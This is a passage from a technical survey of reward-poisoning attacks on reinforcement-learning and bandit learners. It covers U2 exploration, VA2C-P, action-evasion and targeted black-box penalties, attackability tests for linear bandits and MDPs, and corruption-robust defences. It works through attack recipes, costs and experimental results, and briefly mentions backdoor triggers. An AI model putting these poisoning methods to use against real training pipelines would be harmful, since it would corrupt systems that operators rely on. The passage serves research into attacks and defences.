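In an MDP, the right change to a reward also depends on where the action leads and how much the target policy would earn from there. In the earlier two-room example, a robot in the workshop earns 1 whether it heads for the workshop or the corridor. The attacker cannot tell from these rewards how large the penalty for heading for the workshop must be. It has to estimate the transition probabilities from the learner's trajectories, and the learner chooses the actions in them.

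A successful attack therefore stops the attacker from getting more data about non-target actions, because the learner no longer tries them. An attacker who attacks with too little data may set the penalties too low and, as with the constant attack on bandits, have to alter rewards at almost every step. Waiting to gather more data first is not enough either, because a learner left alone settles on its own best policy and neglects the rest of the environment.

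The attacker can assume the worst case for everything it doesn't know and change the rewards more than necessary, as in Rangi and colleagues' attack on learners with unbounded rewards, or it can make the learner explore.

### Making the learner explore

Rakhsha, Zhang, Zhu and Singla take the second approach in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*. They consider L learners that train one after another in the same environment for T steps each, as personal assistants or self-driving systems might. Their attack, U2, uses the first few learners to gather data and imposes the target policy on the rest:

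1. The attacker replaces every reward with a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and records the true rewards and transitions.
2. After each learner, it works out which environments are consistent with the data.
3. It stops exploring once its uncertainty can add no more than m to any penalty.
4. For every later learner, it leaves the target actions alone and gives each other action a penalty large enough for all the environments that remain plausible.

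The attack assumes that, with high probability, the learner takes clearly suboptimal actions in at most SubOpt of its T steps, where SubOpt grows more slowly than T. It also assumes that after T steps the learner finds a policy within α of the best with probability 1 − β. Sublinear regret is enough to ensure both conditions, and the attacker doesn't need to know α, β or SubOpt.

The coin flips work because this assumption forces the learner to try every action in every state. The flips make every policy equally good, but a learner that had hardly tried some action couldn't distinguish this environment from one where the action is slightly better than the others or one where it is slightly worse. It would then choose wrongly too often in one of those two environments, which would violate the assumption.

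The guaranteed amount of data is small. Suppose α = 0.01, β = 0.001, and any policy that uses a certain action spends at least 10% of its time in the relevant state. The formula then guarantees only five observations of that action, with probability one half. A more accurate learner is more useful to the attacker, since the formula guarantees about 500 observations if α is 0.001.

The cost here is an average per step, and it includes a charge of λ whenever a learner departs from the target policy. For an attacker with full knowledge, the bound is

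(Δ* + λ) · SubOpt / T,

where Δ* is the largest penalty that the restricted attack of Rakhsha and colleagues requires. For U2 it is

(k₀ / L) · (R_max + σ√(2 log(2k₀T / p)) + 1 + λ) + (Δ* + λ + m) · SubOpt / T.

Here R_max is the largest absolute mean reward, σ measures the noise, and the bound holds with probability 1 − 4p. The attacker uses at most k₀ learners for exploration, and k₀ grows only with log L. Apart from exploration, the attacker's lack of knowledge therefore adds at most m · SubOpt / T to the bound, and the whole average shrinks towards zero as L and T grow.

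The attacker may need a very large number of observations. One example is the robot with γ = 0.9, a margin of 0.1, noiseless rewards, a thousand learners and p = 0.05. With m = 0.1, the stopping rule requires about 360 million observations of each action in each room. That takes at least 1.4 billion steps, so if each learner trains for a million steps, the attacker will still be exploring when the last learner finishes. With m = 1, the attacker needs about 14 million steps, or at least 15 learners, but the penalty could then be as large as 1.92, when 0.92 would have been enough.

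U2 never imposes the target policy on the learners it uses for exploration. They receive only coin flips as rewards, so the total change to their rewards is proportional to T. If an operator's first fifteen robots learned nothing, the operator would probably investigate before training another. An attacker who has watched earlier learners train normally can use that data instead, but the attack's guarantee then depends on the action those learners tried least.

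An attacker using U2 still needs to know the list of states and actions, the discount factor, the distribution of starting states and the noise level. Like the full-knowledge attack, U2 requires every policy to visit every state. The paper proves its results but doesn't test them in experiments. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues have since described a two-stage black-box attack for environments with a linear structure.

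### Making a deep learner perform badly

The U2 attack counts how often each action occurs in each state. Such counting is impossible in most deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network replaces the table of values and a state may be a list of joint angles that never repeats exactly.

*Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) introduces VA2C-P, an attack on learners that repeatedly collect a batch of experience and then update their policy. The attacker sees each batch before the update and can change its states, actions or rewards. It can alter only a limited number of batches, by a limited amount each, so it must choose which batches to alter and how.

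The attacker keeps its own copy of the learner and a separate value network trained on the true rewards. It uses them to search for the change to a batch that would most reduce the value of the learner's next policy. It then estimates how far this change would move the policy, and alters the batch only if the shift ranks high among those estimated so far, given the remaining budget.

Sun and colleagues tested VA2C-P against four policy-gradient algorithms, including PPO, on five simulated tasks such as balancing a pole and making a robot walk. The attack lowered the learners' rewards more than random changes, which sometimes helped the learner. It also worked, though less well, when the attacker could not see the learner's parameters. Sun and colleagues call this version black-box, but the attacker must train a copy of the learner, so it still has to know which algorithm the learner uses.

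*Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh) describes an attacker that never models the learner. The attacker gives the learner a substitute environment with the same transitions but different rewards, and relies on the learner to find a good policy there. That policy should perform badly in the real environment, and it should use actions whose rewards the attacker leaves unchanged, so that the attacker alters few steps.

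Two attacks are each based on a randomly generated policy. The action evasion attack penalises the learner for taking the random policy's action, or one close to it. In a maze, this would penalise one direction at every position. If that direction were the only way through at some junction, a learner that avoided it would never reach the exit. The action inducing attack instead penalises every action that isn't close to the random policy's.

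Xu, Zeng and Singh tested the attacks on eight simulated tasks. They used two variants of DQN for tasks with discrete actions, and DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO for tasks with continuous ones. They trained each learner ten times and recorded the score of the best policy it found during training. On Hopper, where a one-legged robot learns to hop forward, SAC scored 3,496 without an attack and TD3 scored 3,502. Under attack, the average scores were:

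| Learner and attack | 0.1% of steps changed | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, random steps | 3,468 | 3,414 | 3,355 | 3,492 |
| SAC, action evasion | 3,463 | 3,335 | 2,220 | 55 |
| SAC, action inducing | 3,397 | 3,489 | 2,224 | 2,901 |
| TD3, random steps | 3,580 | 3,524 | 3,482 | 3,021 |
| TD3, action evasion | 3,443 | 2,845 | 159 | 23 |
| TD3, action inducing | 3,452 | 3,072 | 963 | 1,501 |

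Action evasion cut both scores by more than 98% when it changed 2% of the rewards. Action inducing was less reliable, and both learners scored higher when it changed 2% of the rewards than when it changed 1%. Against a dueling DQN, action inducing did better than action evasion on MountainCar, but neither attack worked well on LunarLander. Attacking at random times had little effect on Hopper because it penalises good and bad actions equally often.

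The attacker alters few steps but changes the reward at each one by a large amount. On Hopper it subtracts 25 from the reward at each altered step, while a good policy earns only about 4 per step. If it alters 2% of 600,000 training steps, it subtracts a total of 300,000. The researchers also helped the attacker by setting the penalty from the best and worst possible scores on each task, some of which they estimated by training learners without an attack. An attacker who watches the rewards could probably make a similar estimate, but the experiments don't test this.

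Xu, Zeng and Singh also compared action evasion with VA2C-P on Swimmer, using PPO and the limits and code from Sun and colleagues' paper. The average reward per episode was 30.1 without an attack, 25.5 under VA2C-P and 14.8 under action evasion. Action evasion took about two minutes to compute, compared with two hours for VA2C-P. The comparison covered only one task and one learning algorithm, so it doesn't establish a general ranking.

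### Imposing a chosen policy

A Hopper score of 55 shows that the attacker can make a learner perform badly, but not that it can make the learner follow a chosen policy. A robot can fail at hopping in many ways, and action evasion only determines which actions the learner avoids. Xu, Zeng and Singh list the inability to impose a target policy as a limitation of their attacks.

Sun and colleagues argue that, for an attacker with no knowledge of the environment, lowering performance is usually harder than forcing a target policy, because the attacker must first find out which policies are bad and then lead the learner to one. Xu, Zeng and Singh largely avoid this problem, since a random policy is usually bad. An attacker with a target policy needs one particular behaviour, and if that behaviour is useful, the attacker has to obtain a policy that produces it.

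VA2C-P could impose a policy in two tasks, CartPole and LunarLander, but the target was always to go right. A policy that ignores the state is about the simplest target possible. Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested more varied targets without giving the attacker any knowledge of the algorithm. Their attack subtracts

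Δ · d(a, π_target(s)),

where d is the distance between the learner's action and the target action, scaled so that the largest possible distance is 1.

With discrete actions, d is either 0 or 1, and the attack is the constant attack on bandits extended to many states. It is also the action inducing attack with a chosen policy in place of a random one. It improves on the older attack when actions are continuous. The older attack penalises all actions outside a fixed radius equally, so a wide radius leaves the learner too much freedom, while a narrow one is hard for the learner to find. The new penalty grows with distance, so it shrinks whenever the learner moves closer to the target action.

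The attacker still has to choose Δ without knowing how large it must be. According to U2's theory, an attack on a small MDP that penalizes only non-target actions works if and only if each penalty is at least as large as the one a fully informed attacker would use. A uniform penalty of 1 would therefore work on the robot, which needs 0.92, without the millions of steps that U2 uses to explore. But the attack can fail if the attacker guesses too low, as Xu and Singh observed when Δ was very small.

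Their bound on the total change to the rewards is also weaker than those for bandits, because it grows linearly with T rather than logarithmically. If the learner's actions lie within an average distance δ of the best ones, except with probability p, the total change is at most (δ + p) · T · Δ. Xu and Singh assume that learners can master the altered environment, and they support this assumption with the experiments.

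| Task, learner and penalty Δ | Target policy | Average distance from target, no attack | Average distance under attack | Average change per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, double DQN, 5 | random | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| CartPole, dueling DQN, 5 | expert | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.20 |
| Hopper, DDPG, 20 | random | 0.42 | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| Hopper, DDPG, 20 | expert | 0.52 | 0.21 | 4.2 |
| Walker2d, SAC, 30 | random | 0.31 | 0.10 | 3.0 |
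| Walker2d, SAC, 30 | medium | 0.50 | 0.33 | 9.9 |

The attack worked well on Acrobot, where the learner took the target action in 98% of steps. On Walker2d with a medium target, the learner's actions were still, on average, a third of the maximum distance from the target action. The attacker changed the rewards there by an average of 9.9 per step, about twice what even the expert policy earns. Xu and Singh describe the required budgets as limited, but that doesn't fit this case. With continuous actions, the attacker also has to change nearly every reward, because the learner almost never matches the target action exactly.

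Another problem is that Xu and Singh trained the medium and expert target policies in the same environment, which an attacker without access to that environment could not do. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar objection to test-time attacks that train a substitute policy from scratch. Only the random targets fully fit the black-box setting, and few attackers would want a random policy for its own sake. An attacker could write a simple harmful policy by hand, such as always braking, but the experiments with varied targets do not include one.

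When Xu and Singh stopped the attack after a fixed total change to the rewards, the learner often stayed close to the target for a long time, which makes the attack more practical. As in bandits, a learner that avoids the penalised actions is slow to discover their true rewards. An attack that also raised the target's rewards used up its budget early, and the learner recovered sooner.

### From simulators to deployed systems

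The same simple penalties worked on learners with quite different designs, which is good evidence that hiding the algorithm does not protect a learner. The experiments are a poor guide to what an attack on a deployed system would require. Both papers by Xu and colleagues cite human feedback as a route for attackers, but a program calculates the rewards in their tasks, and the attacker can change any of them after seeing the state and action. A hostile user has far less control. A simple range check would also catch a penalty of 5 in CartPole, where every true reward is 1.

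The numbers may not transfer even between two implementations of the same algorithm. In the Swimmer comparison, unattacked PPO learned much less in Sun and colleagues' code than in Xu, Zeng and Singh's. The learners were also small and trained from scratch. Sun and colleagues' policy networks, for example, had two layers of 64 units.

Later work covers more kinds of learners and more points where an attacker can intervene. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends black-box attacks to stored data. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026), the attacker corrupts the data a learner uses to model its environment, so small errors can grow as the learner plans ahead. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra et al., 2025), the attacker plants a trigger, or backdoor, to use after training.

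Papers still commonly assume that the attacker has full knowledge, even when the attack hardly needs it. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* assumes an attacker who knows both the MDP and the learning algorithm. One of its two methods, flipping rewards, is also weak when the attacker can change only a few steps. Xu, Zeng and Singh found that flipping 1% of the rewards on Hopper lowered TD3's score from 3,502 to 3,157 and didn't lower SAC's.

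Getting access to training may be the larger obstacle for a real attacker, and *Constrained Black-Box Attacks* notes that interfering with training is not always feasible. This is less of a barrier with some newer learners, which keep adapting after deployment. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* studies learners that use recent interactions as context for their next decision. The attacker corrupts their rewards at test time, in a random fraction of steps, so it doesn't need access to the original training.

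## Problems in which no cheap attack exists

The cheap attacks on bandits rely on lowering the other arms' rewards without affecting the target arm. This is not always possible when the learner predicts rewards from features that the arms share. For some combinations of arms and target, no cheap attack can succeed, even if the learner has no defenses.

A problem is attackable for a given target if, for every no-regret learner, some attack with cost o(T) makes the learner choose the target in T − o(T) rounds. Otherwise the problem is intrinsically robust for that target. Proving robustness therefore requires only one no-regret learner that no attack with cost o(T) can steer in this way. Other no-regret learners may still be vulnerable in the same problem.

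### When all arms share one parameter vector

In a linear bandit, an arm with feature vector x has mean reward x·θ, where θ is a parameter vector the learner must estimate. Suppose a news site describes each article by its amounts of politics and sport. An all-politics article is (1, 0), an all-sport article is (0, 1), and the attacker's target article is (0.5, 0.5). If θ = (1, 0.2), their mean rewards are 1, 0.2 and 0.6.

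The target's reward is the average of the rewards for the politics and sport articles, whatever θ is. A learner that fits a single θ will therefore always rate at least one of those articles at least as highly as the target, whatever rewards the attacker reports.

The attack becomes possible if the target is (0.7, 0.7), which has a true mean reward of 0.84. The false parameter (0.6, 0.6) also gives the target a mean reward of 0.84, but it gives each of the other articles only 0.6. To make the learner estimate this parameter, the attacker subtracts 0.4 from the politics article's rewards and adds 0.4 to the sport article's. It has to raise the sport article's rewards because the false parameter's entries must add up to 1.2 to keep the target at 0.84, so lowering one entry requires raising the other.

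Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, turned this reasoning into a general test. The attacker looks for a false parameter θ′ that solves

maximise ε subject to:

- target·θ′ ≥ x·θ′ + ε for the features x of every other arm,
- target·θ′ = target·θ,
- ‖θ′‖ ≤ 1.

The problem is attackable if and only if the largest ε, written ε\*, is positive. The first constraint makes the target best by a margin. The second keeps the target's reward at its true value, so the attacker can leave it alone. The third keeps the false rewards on the same scale as the true ones, since Wang and colleagues assume that θ and all feature vectors have a length of at most 1. (Halving θ brings the news example within this limit.)

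If the limit on length isn't an obstacle, a target with a positive mean reward is safe from cheap attacks exactly when some weighted average of the other feature vectors points in the same direction as the target and is at least as long. The average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which is as long as the first target but shorter than (0.7, 0.7).

In an example by Wang and colleagues, the target arm is (0, 1), the other arms are (1, 2) and (−1, 2), and the true parameter is θ = (1, 1). No cheap attack exists because the average of the other arms is (0, 2), which is twice the target. This protection depends on the arm (−1, 2), even though it earns only 1, the same as the target. Without that arm, an attacker could use the false parameter (−2, 1) to lower the reward of (1, 2) from 3 to 0 while leaving the target's reward at 1.

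Scaling all feature vectors to the same length removes the protection, because an average of several different ones is then always shorter than the target. A system that does this is therefore attackable for every target with a positive mean reward.

Robustness for one target also doesn't imply robustness for the others. In the first news example, the attacker can't make the learner settle on the mixed article, which earns 0.6. But the attacker can make it settle on the sport article, the worst of the three, because the false parameter (0, 0.2) makes that article look best.

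### Why the test works in both directions

If ε\* is positive, the attacker replaces every reward from a non-target arm with one generated by θ′ and leaves the target arm's rewards unchanged. The learner then faces an ordinary linear bandit in which the target arm is best. As with the oracle attack, the learner's regret guarantee bounds both the number of pulls of non-target arms and the attack cost.

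For the other direction, Wang and colleagues use LinUCB, a standard algorithm that estimates θ by regularised least squares and picks the arm with the highest predicted reward plus an exploration bonus. Suppose a cheap attack on LinUCB succeeded.

1. The learner would pull the target in T − o(T) rounds, while the changes to the rewards would total only o(T). Its estimate of the target's reward would therefore approach the true value.
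2. The target's bonus would shrink faster than those of the other arms, which the learner seldom pulls.
3. LinUCB would still have to pick the target, so the target's predicted reward would have to be higher than every other arm's.
4. The learner's own estimate of θ would then satisfy the constraints with a positive ε, which is impossible if ε\* is zero or negative.

Wang and colleagues conclude that ordinary bandits are always attackable, because each arm has its own feature and the attacker can lower each arm's rewards independently. Contextual bandits with a separate parameter vector for each arm can be attacked in the same way. But the proof for ordinary bandits assumes that the false means can fall as far as necessary, and the limit on the length of θ′ can prevent this. If the true means are 0.6 and −0.8 and the second arm is the target, the first arm's false mean would have to be below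 −0.8, which would make θ′ longer than 1.13. A learner that enforces the limit has the same protection as one that accepts only valid ratings.

An attacker who doesn't know θ needs to estimate only the target's mean reward, because the test doesn't otherwise depend on θ. In the first √T rounds of Wang and colleagues' two-stage attack, the attacker reports rewards from an invented environment in which the target is best. The learner therefore mostly pulls the target, and the attacker estimates its mean from the true rewards. The attacker then runs the test with this estimate and, if the result is positive, imposes the matching θ′. Against LinUCB, the total corruption is of order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms. Against Robust Phase Elimination, an algorithm built to tolerate corruption of lower order than √T, the first stage has to be shorter and the total is of order T^(4/5). Over a million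 rounds, these totals are about 32,000 and 63,000, ignoring constants.

The attack on LinUCB also has to cancel the false rewards that the target received in the first stage. It does this by correcting a single reward, and over a million rounds that correction would be about a thousand times as large as the average change it cancels. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a learner with a change detector could notice the switch between stages.

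Wang and colleagues simulated attacks on two learners, using 30 arms, ten features and 10,000 rounds. Both learners pulled the target arm in most rounds, and the total change to the rewards grew more slowly than the number of rounds. However, the simulations drew random problems until they found an attackable one, so they never tested the prediction that attacks fail on other problems. All the feature vectors also had length 1, so any problem in which the target arm had a positive mean reward was attackable.

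### Choosing several arms at once

Shared structure also matters when a learner chooses a set of arms in each round, such as a list of films or the links of a route, and sees a result for each arm. Balasubramanian, Li and colleagues (2023) studied this setting, called combinatorial bandits, in *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits*. There are about 17 trillion ways to pick ten films out of 100, so an attack that treated every list as a separate arm could need more rounds than any learner will play, even if in theory its total change to the rewards grew only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

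Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore use a stricter definition. The attack must start working after a number of rounds that is polynomial in the number of individual arms, and the number of individual results the attacker changes must grow more slowly than T. Every result lies between 0 and 1.

A problem is attackable if the target set becomes the best when the mean of every arm outside it is set to zero. The attack is to report zero for those arms. If another set still beats the target, some learner with low regret will choose the target in at most half of all rounds, whatever is done by an attacker who makes only small total changes to the rewards. Balasubramanian and colleagues leave out ties, where the result depends on how the learner breaks them.

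A target list of recommendations nearly always passes the test, because any other list replaces at least one target film with a film that now appears to get no clicks. Spanning trees, the sets of links that connect every point in a network without loops, are similar. The learner wants the tree with the lowest total cost, so the attacker reports the maximum cost of 1 for every link outside the target. All spanning trees of a network have the same number of links, so the target's total cost then looks lowest.

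Routes between two points can have different numbers of links, which makes some of them robust to attack. Suppose the target route has three links that cost 0.8 each, and a separate route has two links. The target route costs 2.4, but the attacker can't make the two-link route look more expensive than 2. If the target's links cost 0.6 each, the route would cost 1.8 and the attack would succeed.

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested this on a network of 1,892 nodes from Flickr data, with 100 random target routes and 100 they built to be robust. For the random targets, the learner took the target route in a steady share of rounds, and the attack cost grew more slowly than T. For the robust targets, the learner hardly ever took the target route, and the cost grew in proportion to T.

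They also found a problem that is attackable only if the attacker knows the mean rewards. The attacker would accept any of n sets, but it can make only one of them look best and doesn't know which, so it has to get the learner to try them in turn. To make the learner try one set, the attacker must keep the estimate for an arm in each of the other sets low. To move on to another set, it must raise that set's estimate again. Each reversal takes longer than the last because the learner has collected more data, which the new rewards must outweigh. If each takes ten times as many rounds as the one before, reaching the tenth set takes about a billion rounds.

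Other results by Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that attacks on combinatorial bandits are less difficult in practice than they infer. An attack that reports zero reward for everything outside the target works for almost any list or spanning tree, and the attacker doesn't need to know the mean rewards. Their hard example is a specially constructed problem, and they don't determine what an attacker without that knowledge can do when the learner chooses routes.

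### Linear Markov decision processes

Balasubramanian and colleagues note that their test extends to episodic reinforcement learning when the attacker knows the transitions. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a more direct test for linear MDPs, in which every state-action pair has a d-dimensional feature vector φ(s, a). The learner plays T episodes of H steps. At step h, the mean reward is φ(s, a)·θₕ, and the next-state distribution is a mixture of d fixed distributions weighted by φ(s, a). A tabular MDP is the special case in which each state-action pair has its own feature.

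Their definition of attackability requires the learner to follow the target policy in T − o(T) episodes, again at a cost of o(T). Because it covers only the states that the target policy visits at each step, it is less strict than the definition Rakhsha and colleagues use, in which the target policy has to outperform the alternatives in every state.

The attacker chooses false reward parameters θ′ₕ, one vector for each step, to

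maximise ε subject to:

- Q′ₕ(s, π_target(s)) ≥ Q′ₕ(s, a) + ε for every other action a,
- φ(s, π_target(s))·θ′ₕ = φ(s, π_target(s))·θₕ,
- ‖θ′ₕ‖ ≤ √d.

The first two constraints apply at every step h, in every state s the target policy can reach at that step. Q′ₕ(s, a) is the total false reward from taking action a in state s at step h and then following the target policy to the end of the episode.

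The constraints have the same purposes as in the linear bandit. The first requires the Q′ value of each target action to exceed those of the alternatives by at least ε. Using Q′ instead of the immediate reward accounts for the states each action leads to. The second ensures that the attacker leaves the rewards unchanged as long as the learner follows the target policy. The third limits the size of the false rewards. With finitely many states and actions, Q′ is a linear function of the unknown parameters, so standard software can solve the problem. As before, the MDP is attackable if and only if ε\* is positive.

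An attacker who would accept any of several similar policies can run the same test on a set of permitted actions in each state, provided all the resulting policies visit the same states.

### Both halves of the proof

If ε\* is positive, the attacker reports rewards based on θ′ whenever the learner takes a non-target action or reaches a state that the target policy never visits. As in a bandit, the learner's regret R(T) limits these departures, here to at most R(T)/ε\* episodes. Each reward changes by at most 2√d on average, so the total change is at most 2H√d·R(T)/ε\*.

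This argument appears to have a gap. Q′ assumes that the learner returns to the target policy after a detour, but the learner may find a better action in a state that the policy never visits, and the program doesn't constrain the other actions there. In the tabular case, the attacker can lower the rewards of those actions as well, but it may not be able to when they share features with the target policy's own actions.

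To prove the opposite direction, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use LSVI-UCB, which extends LinUCB to linear MDPs. Suppose ε\* is negative but a cheap attack succeeds. The learner then visits every state and action on the target policy's path a number of times proportional to T, so the effect of the false rewards there becomes negligible. Working backwards from the last step, the proof shows that the learner's estimated values on the path approach the true ones. LSVI-UCB chooses the target action only when that action has the highest estimated value plus bonus. In the limit, the learner's estimates therefore yield false reward parameters that satisfy the constraints with ε of at least zero, which contradicts a negative ε\*.

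The third constraint creates a problem in this proof. To satisfy it, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues require the learner's value parameters to have length at most 1/(2S), where S is the number of states. They enforce this limit with a version of LSVI-UCB whose regularisation grows over time and whose regret bound is of order T^(3/4). With ten states, the limit is 0.05. Because feature vectors have length at most 1, the learner can't estimate any value above 0.05, yet the proof also depends on its estimates approaching the true values. The argument looks sound when no false parameters of any length would work, but it is less convincing when only the length limit rules out an attack.

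The case ε\* = 0 is also uncertain. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues count it as robust, but their argument covers only attacks that leave the target's rewards unchanged. The fake-record attack by Zeng and colleagues can break such a tie by raising the target's rewards only slightly.

### How far the test recovers earlier results

With one step per episode, the test reduces to the condition for linear bandits. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also claim to recover the upper threshold of Zhang and colleagues by replacing the limit on length with a limit Δ on each change. Recovering it also requires relaxing the second constraint, because the attack used to derive the threshold changes the target's rewards. In the earlier one-state example with a value gap of 1 and γ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.95, but an attacker who can only lower the other arm's reward needs a Δ of more than 1.

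They also report that ε\* is −0.1 in the two-state counterexample by Rangi and colleagues, which matches the amount by which the target policy falls short of the detour. This value is correct if false rewards can't be negative. If the only limit were the one on length, the attacker could report −0.2 for moving out of state 1, which is enough for the attack to succeed.

The counterexample also depends on where episodes start. If every episode began in state 1, it would be attackable under the new definition even with rewards between 0 and 1. The target policy would never visit state 2, so the attacker could report zero reward for the move to state 2 and for every action there.

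### Attacking without knowing the MDP

In the black-box attack by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, the attacker knows the features but not the reward parameters or the transitions. The attack has two stages, like the one on linear bandits.

In the first stage, which lasts √T episodes, the attacker reports rewards designed to make the target policy look best. This requires estimating only how each action affects the value of the next state, not the full transition probabilities. As the learner begins to follow the target policy, the attacker records the true rewards. In the second stage, it uses these records to estimate how much better than the target action each alternative might be, and sets a penalty large enough to cover the uncertainty. It also spreads a correction over later target actions to cancel the false rewards from the first stage.

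The total change to the rewards is of order

d^(3/2) · H^(5/2) · S · T^(3/4),

ignoring logarithms. A longer first stage costs more but gives better estimates, and √T balances the two. The bound becomes useful only after an enormous number of episodes. With ten features, ten steps and 20 states, it is about 200,000·T^(3/4), while an attacker who changed every reward by the maximum of 1 would spend only 10T. The bound is the smaller of the two only after about 10¹⁷ episodes.

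The theorem also has demanding conditions. The learner must belong to a particular family of optimistic, model-based algorithms. The attacker needs a set of states that the learner cannot leave, and sufficiently varied data from them. The theorem assumes that the first stage succeeds early, that a suitable correction exists, and that the learner's regret is limited after the switch between stages. The limit on regret is one of the harder conditions to establish. If either stage fails its test, the algorithm returns "non-attackable", but Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues point out that a different attack might still work.

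### Testing the predictions on learned features

Few realistic tasks come with features that make them linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used contrastive representation learning to train a neural network to find features that make them approximately linear. Training is random, so different runs on the same task produced different features, and the test classed some as attackable and others as robust. The researchers stopped training early and adjusted its settings to collect 100 attackable and 100 robust sets of features for each task.

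A white-box attack then ran for up to 20,000 episodes. In Half-Cheetah, where a simulated two-legged robot normally learns to run forwards, the attacker tried to make it run backwards. In MountainCar, the attacker tried to make the car climb the wrong hill, and in Pendulum, to make the learner hold the pendulum out sideways instead of upright. In FrozenLake, a small grid world, the attack succeeded if the learner failed to reach the prize.

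| Task | Predicted attackable: attacker's goal reached | Predicted robust: attacker's goal not reached |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |
| FrozenLake | 98% | 93% |

A second measure compared the attack cost with a straight line fitted to the start of each run. The cost fell below the line in every case predicted to be attackable and stayed above it in 92% to 100% of the cases predicted to be robust.

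These correlations are strong, and they cover both halves of the prediction, which the experiments on linear bandits did not. The evidence for robustness is still the weaker half, because a failed run shows only that one attack failed, whereas the theorem concerns every cheap attack. The attacker did reach its goal in 7% to 12% of the supposedly robust cases, but this doesn't refute the theorem, because that measure ignores the attack cost. Some attacks may also have failed because the features came from a training run that stopped early. Such features may be poor, and a learner that uses them might struggle to learn the behaviour the attacker wants even from unpoisoned rewards.

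The experiments also show that robustness depends on how the learner represents the task. Half-Cheetah can be attackable with one set of learned features and robust with another, even though the robot, its movements and its true rewards are the same. In the main text, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues warn that the guarantee may not hold for the original task. But they conclude that the test accurately predicts attack success in the original environments, which is a stronger claim than the theory supports.

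The test is more sensitive to errors in the features than to errors in the rewards or transitions. In a separate experiment with artificial linear MDPs, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues added random noise to the test's inputs. Noise in the rewards hardly affected clear cases, but it lowered agreement to 60% for problems with ε\* between −0.1 and 0.1. Noise in the transitions never changed the result, while noise in the features often reversed it, even at low levels. In a realistic task, the features are the part that someone has to approximate.

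## Defences and what they assume

In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*, Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) presented an algorithm whose regret grows only in proportion to the total change to the rewards. A year later, Liu and Shroff proved that an attacker can steer any bandit algorithm with logarithmic regret with little total change to the rewards. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about who moves first, how much the attacker can change, and how much regret the learner accepts when nobody attacks.

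### Who moves first

Lykouris and colleagues assume that the attacker fixes its changes to the rewards before the learner picks an arm. Rangi and colleagues call such an attacker weak. Their strong attacker, like the one in Jun and colleagues' work, sees the chosen arm before changing the reward.

Suppose a learner pulls an apparently poor arm at random in 1% of rounds, and the attacker wants to lower every reward from that arm by 0.5. A strong attacker can wait until the arm is pulled and then subtract 0.5. A weak attacker has to commit to the change before each pull, so it must do so in every round, for a total corruption of 50 on average per pull affected. This protects only randomised learners. UCB's next choice follows from its past rewards, so a weak attacker who has seen them can predict when the arm will be pulled.

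BARBAR, a bandit algorithm that Gupta, Koren and Talwar published in 2019, picks arms at random. Rangi and colleagues report that its regret against a weak attacker is of order KC + (log T)², where K is the number of arms, C is the total change to the rewards and T is the number of rounds. The learner doesn't need to know C in advance, and the attacker can't make the regret linear in T unless C is proportional to T.

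Defending against a strong attacker is harder, but a learner can still do it if it knows C, the total change the attacker makes to the rewards. That change moves the average of an arm with N pulls by at most C/N, so the learner can add C/N to each arm's exploration bonus. It then keeps pulling an inferior arm until C/N falls below the arm's shortfall, which adds about C to the regret per arm whether or not anyone attacks.

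Zuo cites He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), who showed that if a learner has regret R(T) without an attack, a strong attacker with a budget of order R(T) can make its regret linear. A learner that withstands every strong attacker with budget C must therefore have regret of more than order C on some problems even without an attack. Liu and Shroff's theorem covers learners with logarithmic regret, which can't withstand a budget much larger than log T.

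| Attacker | Regret when the total change is C | Total change that can make regret linear |
|---|---|---|
| Moves first, learner doesn't know C | KC + (log T)² | order T |
| Moves second, learner knows C | √T + C log T | more than the C the learner planned for |
| Moves second, learner doesn't know C | √T + C log T + C² | order √T |
| Moves second, learner has logarithmic clean regret | no guarantee beyond order log T | order log T |

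The two middle rows come from *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, by Wang and colleagues, gives algorithms for ordinary bandits in the same two cases. Learners designed for adversarial rewards are also vulnerable. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* shows that a strong attacker can steer any no-regret learner of this type with total reward changes that grow sublinearly with the number of rounds.

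### The price of exploring more

Epsilon-greedy shows the trade-off in its simplest form. Take two arms with means of 0.9 and 0.5, where the worse arm is the target. Without an attack, each exploratory pull of the worse arm costs the learner 0.4. Under attack, each exploratory pull of the better arm costs the attacker 0.4, ignoring any margin for noise. The learner explores both arms equally often, so the two totals are the same. Over a million rounds:

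| Exploration probability | Exploratory pulls of each arm | Clean regret | Attack cost | Regret under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/t | 14 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 400,000 |
| 200/t | 950 | 380 | 380 | 400,000 |
| 10% in every round | 50,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 380,000 |

The learner gives up one unit of reward for each unit it adds to the attack cost, but the higher cost may exceed an attacker's fixed budget. If the learner explores at a constant rate, no attack with cost o(T) can succeed.

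Zuo turns constant exploration into a defence. Since no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret against every strong attacker with a sublinear budget, Zuo measures success by the share of the best possible reward that the learner collects. The aim is

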